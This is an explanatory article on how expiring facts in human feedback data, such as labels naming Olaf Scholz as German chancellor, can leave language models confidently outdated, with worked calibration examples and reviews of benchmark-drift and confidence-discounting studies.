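# Expiring facts in human feedback data and their effect on model calibration

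## Feedback labels, the dates attached to them, and calibration

Developers train language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human feedback, which consists of answers people wrote for a model to imitate and judgements people made between answers a model had produced. Much of this feedback states facts. Some are stable, such as the chemical symbol for gold. Others are volatile, meaning they are likely to change within months or years, such as who holds an office, what a train ticket costs or what a tax rule allows. An annotator can label a volatile fact correctly, but the label may be wrong by the time a user asks the finished model about it. Besides teaching the model an outdated fact, such a label may train it to state that fact, and others like it, with more confidence than is warranted.

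### How labels enter training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer takes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts a network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of later training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

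That change of manner starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but replaces the web text with demonstrations. A demonstration is an answer that a person wrote, or that a developer chose as an example of a good answer. If the demonstration for a question is "The German chancellor is Olaf Scholz", fine-tuning raises the probability of those tokens after that question. According to Lambert, early fine-tuning used about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people, while the Tülu 3 set has about a million, mostly generated by other models.

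To create a preference label, an annotator sees two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives. A change of chancellor can therefore damage a preference label in more than one way. If one answer named Scholz and the other Merz, the change reverses the right choice. If both named Scholz and the annotator chose the clearer or more assured one, the change makes both wrong, but the label still marks that one as better.

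Developers usually turn preference labels into a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 human comparisons. For each comparison their training minimises

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

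where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. With the preferred answer two points ahead it falls to 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction the annotator chose. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores: the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its fine-tuned starting point.

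None of these formulas has a term for time, so unless a developer adds one, a judgement from two years ago counts as much as one from last week.

Developers now vary this pattern. They repeat the stages many times, some train directly on preference labels without a reward model, and many add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Models also now do much of the annotation. According to Lambert, synthetic text has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, while the leading laboratories still highly value human preference labels. A language model used as an annotator has its own limits on how recent its facts are.

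### Four dates and one chancellor

Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as chancellor, Germany's head of government, on 6 May 2025 (DW, *Germany's Chancellor Friedrich Merz stumbles into office*, 2025). The Bundestag, the German parliament, elected him that day on a second ballot with 325 votes, nine more than he needed (dpa, *Friedrich Merz is German Chancellor*, 2025). He was still chancellor on 29 November 2026, when Karnitschnig's *Germany's accidental chancellor* (2026) assessed his record.

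Whether a model's pretraining text covers such an event depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which that text contains little or nothing. This date is less exact than developers' announcements suggest. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. Anthropic declared a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025, the month of the change in Berlin. The test found one drop at December 2024, close to the declared date, and an earlier one at February 2023, after which the model refused nearly half the questions. Asking a model for its own cutoff is also unreliable. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI gave. *Dated Data* (2024) traces part of the inexactness to web collections that contain a good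 deal of text older than their own date, so a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 may have learned the tax code of 2022.

Suppose an annotator wrote a demonstration for a model with Claude Sonnet 4's declared cutoff. Of the dates below, only the label date and the training date are invented.

| Date | Event | Right answer to "Who is the German chancellor?" |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Knowledge cutoff | Olaf Scholz |
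| 10 March 2025 | Label date: the annotator writes "Olaf Scholz" | Olaf Scholz |
| April 2025 | Training date: the developer fine-tunes on the label | Olaf Scholz |
| 6 May 2025 | The Bundestag elects Merz | Friedrich Merz |
| 29 November 2026 | Query date: a user asks the deployed model | Friedrich Merz |

The query date is 629 days after the label date. The answer "Olaf Scholz" is correct for only the first 57 of those days.

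The training date can also fall after the change. Lambert writes that vendors typically deliver preference labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, so even one purchase has several label dates. Public collections stay in use far longer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a recent model, Qwen 3 4B, on OASST1, a set of conversations that volunteers and other contributors wrote for a 2023 release. Any "current" office-holder in it dates from 2023 or before. A developer could re-check such a set on the training date and remove what has already lapsed, but even a careful check in April 2025 would have found nothing wrong with the label in the table.

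### Three faults that look alike

The label in the table is an expired label. It was correct on its label date, so whoever wrote it made no mistake, but it is wrong on the query date.

If the label were instead dated 10 June 2025 and the annotator still wrote "Olaf Scholz", it would be out of date when written. The annotator may have relied on memory, an old web page or a chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists haste and inattention among the ordinary causes of bad labels, and adds that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots. A chatbot with a January 2025 cutoff and no web search has no pretraining text about Merz as chancellor, so demonstrations written entirely by models can contain the same error.

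The remaining fault can occur even when the label is correct. On 10 June 2025 the annotator writes "Friedrich Merz", and the developer uses the answer to fine-tune a model whose pretraining text ends in January. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for stating a fact it could not have learned from that text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that models learn such examples slowly and give more wrong answers about other facts as they learn them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the damage to interference between new facts and similar facts already stored. Becker and colleagues argue that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge encourage guessing because they reward valid-looking answers when the model is uncertain.

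False confidence from old feedback is a question about expired labels, which are easy to confuse with labels that have other faults. A stored label naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor reads the same whether it was written in March 2025, when it was correct, or in June, when it was wrong, so only a recorded date can distinguish the two. Better fact-checking would have stopped the June label but approved the March one. Replacing "Scholz" with "Merz" throughout the data would update both, but a model with a January 2025 cutoff would then train on a label newer than its knowledge.

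Gekhman and colleagues worked with correct answers that the model had not already learned. An expired label is often one the model learned in pretraining that is no longer true, so their result applies to expired labels only by inference.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

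ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here are ten invented answers, grouped by confidence into bands 0.2 wide, with empty bands omitted. One of the wrong answers in the top band is "Olaf Scholz", given on 29 November 2026 with confidence 0.95.

| Confidence band | Confidence of each answer | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
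| Above 0.8 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The top band contributes 5/10 × 0.34 = 0.17, the middle band 3/10 × 0.033 = 0.01, and the bottom band nothing. The ECE is 0.18.

The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so an underconfident model can score the same 0.18 as an overconfident one. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) raises this objection, which is serious when the suspected problem is overconfidence. A simple supplement is average confidence minus accuracy over all the answers. In the example, that is 0.78 − 0.60 = +0.18, and the plus sign indicates overconfidence.

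Measured calibration depends on what counts as the model's confidence. Token probability is the probability the network assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read it directly by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Verbalised confidence is the confidence expressed in the model's output, either as a number ("95% sure") or in words such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats the stated percentage and the verbal hedge as separate signals, and adds another, how often an answer recurs over repeated samples.

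Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. For Google's small Gemma-3-4B model, which got about 16% of the answers right, ECE was 0.50 by token probability and 0.78 by stated confidence. However, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that the gap in calibration varied by language. Stated confidence was clearly worse on exam questions in African languages (an ECE of 0.56, against 0.43 for token probability) but about level with token probability in English. Earlier studies disagree about which signal is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even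 when the answers stay the same.

An expired demonstration could affect either signal. It raises the token probability of "Olaf Scholz", and its unhedged wording also gives the model a pattern for phrasing answers. An experiment that measures only one effect doesn't show whether the other occurs.

A wrong answer and an overconfident answer are different failures. Suppose a model is asked in November 2026 who the chancellor of Germany is. It answers "Olaf Scholz" with confidence 0.55, and 55% of all its answers at that level are right. The answer is wrong, but the model is well calibrated at that level. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow the comparison with a weather forecaster, whose forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't a mistake just because it rained. A model could also correctly answer "Friedrich Merz" with confidence 0.95 and be overconfident,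 if only 60% of its answers at 0.95 are right. One answer naming Scholz after he left office is therefore enough to show an error, but showing miscalibration takes many answers, each with a confidence attached. A model that declines to answer or replies "I don't know" avoids the error but leaves no answer to score, so a study has to count abstentions separately.

Overconfidence also has causes unrelated to dates. Base models are often well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. An assistant may therefore be overconfident even if every label in its training set is current. To attribute any of the excess confidence to expired labels, a study needs to compare the model with the same model trained on current labels, or at least compare its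 confidence on volatile facts with its confidence on stable ones.

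## Why an expired label could make a model overconfident

A model that is well calibrated on the day annotators label its training data can be overconfident two years later, because its confidence stays the same while some of its answers stop being true.

### Calibration as of the label date

Training tends to produce calibration because a miscalibrated model is easy to improve. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss, so training that minimises loss should close the gap. This calibration is always relative to a particular set of questions and correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the correct answers are the ones annotators gave on the label date.

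Training also penalises a model for lowering its confidence to allow for later changes in the facts. Suppose a model answers a set of volatile questions with confidence 0.90 and agrees with the labels on 90% of them. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the model's average loss is 0.33. In the example below, a confidence of 0.55 would suit the same questions about two years later, but using it on the label date would raise the loss to 0.62.

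At best, then, the model is calibrated to the label date. Let c be its confidence on a group of answers, and suppose that a share c of them was right on that date. Let S be the share of those right answers that are still right on the query date. Accuracy has fallen to cS, and the excess confidence is

c − cS = c(1 − S)

This assumes that no wrong answer becomes right during the time gap, but occasionally one does. For example, naming Merz as German chancellor was wrong in 2024 but became right in May 2025.

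Suppose a model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, and one fifth of the questions concern volatile facts. These facts change at a rate of 0.25 a year, or once every four years on average, so the share still unchanged after t years is e^(−0.25t).

| Time gap | S | Accuracy on volatile questions | Excess confidence on volatile questions | Excess confidence over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
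| None | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 year | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.199 | 0.040 |
| 2 years | 0.607 | 0.546 | 0.354 | 0.071 |
| 4 years | 0.368 | 0.331 | 0.569 | 0.114 |

After two years, the model gets 55% of the volatile questions right but still answers them with a confidence of 0.90. Averaged over all questions, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 0.071, because it answers the stable questions, which are four fifths of the total, as accurately as before. ECE is also 0.071, because the model gives both kinds of question the same confidence and they fall into the same band. If accuracy on the stable questions were 0.99 instead of 0.90, overall accuracy would be 0.90 and both measures would be almost zero, but the model would be just as overconfident for a user who asked only about office-holders and prices.

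Figures from Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, allow a rough check of the accuracy term. They scored question-answering systems trained on 2018 answers on 322 time-dependent questions, first against the 2018 answers and then against those of 2021. Of these answers, 165 had not changed, so S is 0.51. A system built on Google's T5 model scored 36.0% against the old answers, so the formula predicts 18.4% against the new ones, and the measured score was 17.4%. For a second system, which looks up passages in Wikipedia, the prediction is 19.4% and the measured score was 17.1%. Both predictions were slightly too high, which suggests that the answers the systems had got right changed a little more often than the rest. Calibration also worsened.

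Assistants are seldom perfectly calibrated to begin with, because reinforcement learning tends to damage calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues also found. If accuracy on the label date is a, lower than c, the later overconfidence is (c − a) + a(1 − S). The first term is the overconfidence the model already had, and the second is the part due to expiry. With c at 0.90, a at 0.80 and a two-year gap, the sum is 0.10 + 0.31. Measuring calibration only on the query date gives the total but not the size of each part.

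### Prices, terms of office and laws

A constant yearly rate is a simplification that fits some volatile facts better than others. It fits prices best, since they change often and mostly in small steps. How long a price label stays correct also depends on its precision. A fare quoted to the cent is wrong after the first increase, while "about €50" may still be right after several. Excess confidence therefore builds up gradually across a large pool of prices.

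Fixed terms of office end on known dates. A US presidential term ends on 20 January, so a label from 1 December 2024 naming Joe Biden as president would expire in 50 days, while one from 1 February 2025 naming Donald Trump could stay correct for almost four years. The age of such a label matters less than whether a handover has happened since. If a group of offices all change hands on one day, S drops from 1 to 0 and all of the model's confidence in the old answers becomes excess.

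Laws change on an effective date, often announced months ahead, and only within one jurisdiction. A label that gives "the minimum wage" may expire in one US state and remain correct in another. If the annotator left out the state, nobody can tell from the label whether it has expired. Legal answers can also reverse, whereas prices only change by degree. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) assembled 317 questions whose accepted answers had reversed, 100 of them in law. The study gave models outdated documents to read rather than training them on outdated labels, so it is evidence about how laws change, not about the effect of expired labels.

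### A preference formula with no date

The reward-model loss given earlier comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with r the reward model's score and σ the same function as in the loss,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = e^r(x, A) ÷ (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

As Lambert points out, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If answer A names Scholz, answer B names Merz and A scores two points higher, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers A. The probability is the same for March 2025 and November 2026, because the formula's only inputs are the prompt and the answers. A date can affect the result only if someone writes that date into the prompt or an answer.

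*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) connects the missing time term to the origins of reinforcement learning in control problems, where engineers could assume a stable reward, whereas human preferences drift. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adds time to the score, written as r(x, A, t), which requires a recorded date for every label, and gives older comparisons less weight. Its simulations covered changes in opinion and taste, though, and facts expire less evenly. A discount based on age alone would weaken a label about the symbol for gold, which stays the same, as fast as a label about who is chancellor, which can change.

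The missing date matters even when both answers in a comparison are correct. Suppose that on 10 March 2025 an annotator sees these two:

- "The German chancellor is Olaf Scholz."
- "As of 10 March 2025, the German chancellor is Olaf Scholz."

Suppose an annotator compares two answers that name Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, one with a date and one without, and prefers the undated answer because it is shorter. The date is the main difference between the answers, so training on this label lowers the score of answers that contain one. The undated answer has been false since Scholz left office on 6 May 2025, but the dated answer is still true of the day it mentions.

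A preference label about a fact that never expires can have the same training effect. An annotator who prefers "The symbol for gold is Au" to "As of March 2025, the symbol for gold is Au" has made a sensible choice that will not go out of date. But if the reward model learns to score answers with date phrases lower in general, the assistant will also omit those phrases when it names a chancellor. Removing every expired label would not fix this problem.

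The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong, and experiments have measured a bias toward confident wording. There is also evidence that training on style preferences can affect facts. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), most preference pairs differed only in style, and standard training on them suppressed facts the model had just learned. The model then scored 0.738 on questions about facts that change with time, lower than before preference training. With a loss corrected for style, it scored 0.982. The pairs were synthetic and the study did not measure confidence, so its relevance to expired labels is only an inference.

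Models usually answer without hedging or stating their assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Some of its questions lacked a detail needed to settle the answer, much as "Who is the chancellor?" lacks a date. Models stated an assumption or noted what was missing in 27 of 471 attempts to answer these questions. These figures do not show whether preference labels or something else caused the behaviour.

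### One obsolete answer or a general habit

An expired label could make a model overconfident about one fact or about a whole class of questions. On the narrow hypothesis, the model memorises one obsolete answer. It names Scholz as Germany's chancellor with high confidence, but the label doesn't change its answers about the prime minister of Japan. On the broad hypothesis, the model learns from many unhedged answers to name current office-holders without a caveat, even for countries the annotators never covered.

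The two hypotheses call for different remedies. Replacing "Scholz" with "Merz" corrects a memorised answer, but the new label is as plain as the old one and would reinforce the habit just as much. Memorisation also limits the excess confidence to the facts that annotators labelled, whereas a habit could extend it to every volatile fact a user might ask about. Researchers have tested how far a label's effect spreads, but mostly with wrong or unfamiliar answers rather than expired ones.

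On either hypothesis, expired labels behave differently from random errors. If 100 demonstrations answer the same question and 20 of them contain random wrong names, a model that minimises its loss gives the right name a probability of about 0.80, so the errors lower its confidence. If careful annotators instead wrote all 100 in March 2025 and named Scholz as Germany's chancellor, the loss-minimising probability for "Scholz" is close to 1, even though all 100 labels are wrong after 6 May. Collecting more labels in the same month would average out random errors but strengthen the outdated answer.

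Common methods for finding bad labels look for disagreement, but expired labels may not produce any. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons. For about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, which suggested that the label might be wrong. Reversing the most suspect labels improved the reward model. But if every label about Germany's chancellor favoured Scholz, all ten models would favour him too, and the method would find nothing to correct after he left office.

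Labels disagree when some were written before a fact changed and some after. If half the annotators wrote before 6 May 2025 and half after, the data contain both names, and the loss-minimising model splits its probability between them. Its confidence falls, but for a poor reason, because the formula counts the change as disagreement about a single fact.

### Two reasons why training might reward guessing

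In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to make things up. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already has that fact from pretraining, fine-tuning teaches it to report what it has stored. If another demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model does not have that fact, fine-tuning teaches it to answer without a stored fact to draw on. Annotators cannot avoid this because they do not know which facts the model has.

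Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retells the argument and divides the second case into two possibilities, much like the narrow and broad hypotheses. The model may memorise the single pair, which does little harm, or it may generalise and learn to invent answers. Goldberg recommends reinforcement learning because invented answers are mostly wrong and get low scores. This works only if the scorer can identify wrong answers, and a reward model trained on labels from March 2025 will not mark "Olaf Scholz" as wrong.

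An expired label differs from the harmless *Star Wars* case, even though the model usually has the old fact from pretraining. The annotator of 10 March 2025 knew that Scholz was still in office, which a model with a January cutoff did not. The undated demonstration trains the model to carry a January fact forward to March without comment. This extends Schulman's argument by inference, and none of these sources tests it.

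The argument has met objections. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than its base model did. Gekhman and colleagues later tested the conjecture and found extra errors that fit it, but they measured accuracy, not confidence. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a rival explanation, interference. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Those mistakes did not appear when a code-like string replaced the city-like name. If they came from a general habit of guessing, they should not depend on what the new name looks like.

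Kalai and colleagues identify grading as another incentive to guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05 points, compared with zero for abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and a model that is 55% sure of "Olaf Scholz" would have an expected score of −3.5 points for answering.

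Kalai and colleagues' argument holds even when the answer key is current, and they do not discuss expired answers. An old key makes the problem worse. In November 2026, a grader using a key from March 2025 would still award the point for "Olaf Scholz" and give nothing for "I don't know" or "Friedrich Merz". Adding "as of March 2025" to "Olaf Scholz" would earn nothing extra. A developer who selects or trains models on such scores would favour the confident outdated answer.

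### The objection from pretraining

Even if this argument is right, feedback labels may not matter much. The survival formula works equally well with the knowledge cutoff in place of the label date. A model trained on web text up to January 2025 would name Scholz in November 2026 even if no annotator had mentioned him. Pretraining also uses far more text than feedback training does and makes larger adjustments to the network. Lambert notes that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically 10 to 100 times smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak rate fell by a factor of 30. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining.

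Pretraining text also favours older facts, because a fact that held for years has accumulated many mentions, while its replacement starts with few. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) suggests this as one reason why models repeat superseded medical findings. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models on facts that had changed. In about 4% to 10% of the retained cases, depending on the model, the older fact was preferred even though a cue about time could bring out the newer one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias that doesn't involve change over time, in which a model can answer "Albert Einstein" to a description that explicitly rules him out, because the association with relativity is so frequent. The older text that *Dated Data* found in web collections adds to the bias towards older facts.

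A serious objection to the narrow hypothesis is that, for most expired labels, the model would probably have given the old answer anyway, and the label at most raises its probability. The exceptions are labels for facts that became true after the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while preference data collected later can contain newer information. If a minister took office after the cutoff and left before the query date, a model without web search that confidently names this minister probably learned the name in later training.

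The broad hypothesis is easier to defend because it concerns how a model answers, which fine-tuning can change with relatively little data. Web text often carries dates, in headlines and in phrases such as "in 2023", so a base model can associate different office-holders with different years, whereas a plain demonstration gives the name without the year. Models also tend to lose calibration after pretraining, which old web text alone does not easily explain. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident regardless of the dataset. Fresh labels may therefore produce much of the same overconfidence as expired ones.

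## Old answer sets checked against the present

Researchers have checked old answers mainly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. A benchmark's reference answers date from no later than its release, so anyone can check them years later and count how many have expired. A question with a reference answer has the same form as a demonstration in feedback data and goes out of date in the same way, though benchmarks are not themselves feedback data.

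### Five benchmarks in July 2025

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-checked the answers in TriviaQA (released in 2017), BoolQ and Natural Questions (2019), TruthfulQA (2022) and SelfAware (2023). In SelfAware, the reference answer to a question about the world's most populous country is China, but by 2025 the right answer was India.

The first step was to find the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. A language model, Qwen2.5 14B, classified each question three times, and the majority label was used. When checked against human judgements of 150 questions, it identified every time-sensitive question and was 90% accurate overall. Its errors were all false positives, and they imply that about one in six flagged questions was not time-sensitive.

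An automated search then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first, which settled 22.3% of the questions. It broke each remaining question into smaller ones and searched the wider web, with at most 15 attempts. People checked 105 of the results and judged 89.52% of them accurate. A language model then compared pairs of answers and judged whether they stated the same fact, with 97% accuracy.

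The study has three measures, and each is a share of the time-sensitive questions only:

- The Dataset Drift Score is the share whose reference answer differs from the current answer.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer but the old reference marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share on which a model matches the current answer, minus the share on which it matches the reference. A positive gap means the model is closer to the present than the benchmark is.

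If a reference answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and a model answered "Friedrich Merz" in November 2026, the question would raise all three.

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Expired share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
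| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The drift scores run from 24% to 64%, but even for BoolQ the expired answers make up less than a tenth of the benchmark.

The highest drift score, for BoolQ, is too high to fit the study's other results, and the lowest, for Natural Questions, is too low. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched the current answer 77.78% of the time and the reference 73.33% of the time, so it must have matched both on at least 51% of the questions. Where one reply matches both, the reference hasn't expired, so at most 49% of the references can have expired. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini matched only one of the two answers on 35% of the time-sensitive questions. This can happen only where the two answers differ, so at least 35% of the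 references should have expired. Occasional mistakes in comparing answers are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Both drift scores are also identical, to two decimal places, to Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy against current answers on the same benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. With these limits, the expired share of all questions would be at most 6.7% for BoolQ and at least 3.6% for Natural Questions.

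Wrong lookups probably inflate all five scores, because they usually disagree with the reference answer whether or not the fact has changed. If every wrong lookup disagreed, and 10.5% of lookups were wrong, TriviaQA's 37% would mean a true share of about 30%, and SelfAware's 28% would mean about 20%. A reference answer that was wrong from the start also counts as drift, because the search retrieved only the present answer, not the one that was correct on the label date.

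The estimated share of time-sensitive questions depends on the classifier. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained one on questions that linguists had labelled as changeable or not. It classified 18% of the questions in Natural Questions and 6% of those in TriviaQA as changeable, about two to three times the figures in the table.

The old references penalised up-to-date models. Across the eight models and five benchmarks, the Evaluation Misleading Rate ranged from 7.56% to 24.06% and exceeded 10% in 32 of the 40 combinations. It was highest for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, where it would lower the model's overall benchmark score by about 2.5 points. The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 28 combinations. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on BoolQ, matching 70% of the references but only 58% of the current answers.

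Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text, which the models did not see in those tests. When Jiang and colleagues added the passages, GPT-4o mini's gap went from +4.4 points to −14.9, so the old text brought back old answers without further training.

The study recorded no confidence for any model, so it measures how labels age without showing what they do to calibration.

### The same answers scored against 2018 and 2021

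The closest measurement of lost calibration comes from Zhang and Choi, whose accuracy figures were used above to check the survival formula. Their questions come from SituatedQA, for which annotators recorded both earlier answers and 2021 answers. 48% of the answers had changed in between.

Both systems were trained on 2018 answers. T5 answers from what it learned in training, while DPR reads a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A small separate model, also trained on 2018 answers, used each system's own probabilities and its internal representation of the question to estimate the probability that its answer was right. In the results below, "confidence" means this estimate, not raw token probability or verbalised confidence.

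T5's ECE rose from 0.13 against the 2018 answers to 0.26 against the 2021 answers, and DPR's rose from 0.22 to 0.43. The systems gave the same answers with the same confidence both times, so the whole increase comes from the change in the answer key.

DPR's ECE rose by 21 points, the same amount as its accuracy fell, which is what we would expect if the system was already overconfident and its confidence did not change. T5 lost 19 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by only 13, possibly because it was underconfident on some groups of answers in 2018. As accuracy in such a group falls, it first gets closer to the stated confidence, so ECE improves before it gets worse.

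The ranking of answers by confidence also got worse. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. It fell from 0.82 to 0.77 for T5 and from 0.74 to 0.63 for DPR. Suppose a developer in 2018 showed users only answers above a confidence cut-off, chosen so that 55% of them would be right. With the same cut-off in 2021, 27% of the answers shown would have been right for T5 and 22% for DPR.

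Zhang and Choi then used hindsight to set confidence to zero on questions whose answers had changed. ECE fell to 0.12 for T5 and 0.17 for DPR, slightly below the 2018 levels. The outdated answers were still wrong, but at zero confidence they no longer added to the calibration error.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

A deployed system can't look back to see how long a fact lasted, so Zhang and Choi trained a model to predict how long a fact will stay true. They turned each question and answer into a statement, added the word "lasting" and two blanks, and had BERT, a small language model from Google, choose among 13 durations from seconds to centuries. The training examples came from Wikidata, a public database that records when facts such as terms of office began and ended, and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as one about a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. On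 the SituatedQA facts, more than 60% of the predictions were within three years of the true duration.

The predicted duration then reduces the system's confidence:

adjusted confidence = c × P(d > m)

Here c is the original confidence, d is how long the fact lasts, and m is the time between the training date and the query date, in this case three years. P(d > m) is the predicted probability that the fact lasts longer than m.

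A poster by Zhang and Choi shows how the predicted duration of a fact changes a system's confidence in its answers to two questions asked in 2021. For the world's tallest building, the system answers "Burj Khalifa" with 90% confidence. The predicted duration of such a fact is about ten years, with a 5% probability that it ends within three, so the adjusted confidence is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. For the singer of the American anthem at the Super Bowl, the system answers "Pink" with 80% confidence. The singer usually changes each year, and the predicted probability that the answer lasts three years or less is 90%, so the adjusted confidence is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

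The formula measures a fact's age from the training date, although the fact may already have been true for years. Olaf Scholz became chancellor in December 2021, but on 29 November 2026, a label from March 2025 naming him is 1.7 years old. If the predictor expected a chancellor to stay for about four years, the formula would retain most of the confidence in that label. Counted from the day he took office, those four years would have ended in December 2025. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this limitation and give a similar example. Their system predicted that an answer about Iceland's last eruption, in 2010, would hold for ten years, and so missed the eruption of March 2021.

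| Treatment of confidence, scored against 2021 answers | ECE for T5 | ECE for DPR |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Set to zero where the answer had changed | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Discounted by predicted duration | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Lowered by the same amount for every answer | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper reports that its approach cuts ECE by 50 to 60%. Before rounding, using predicted durations cut ECE by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. The hindsight version cut it by 56% and 60%, respectively, so the upper part of the reported range seems to come from a method that no deployed system could use.

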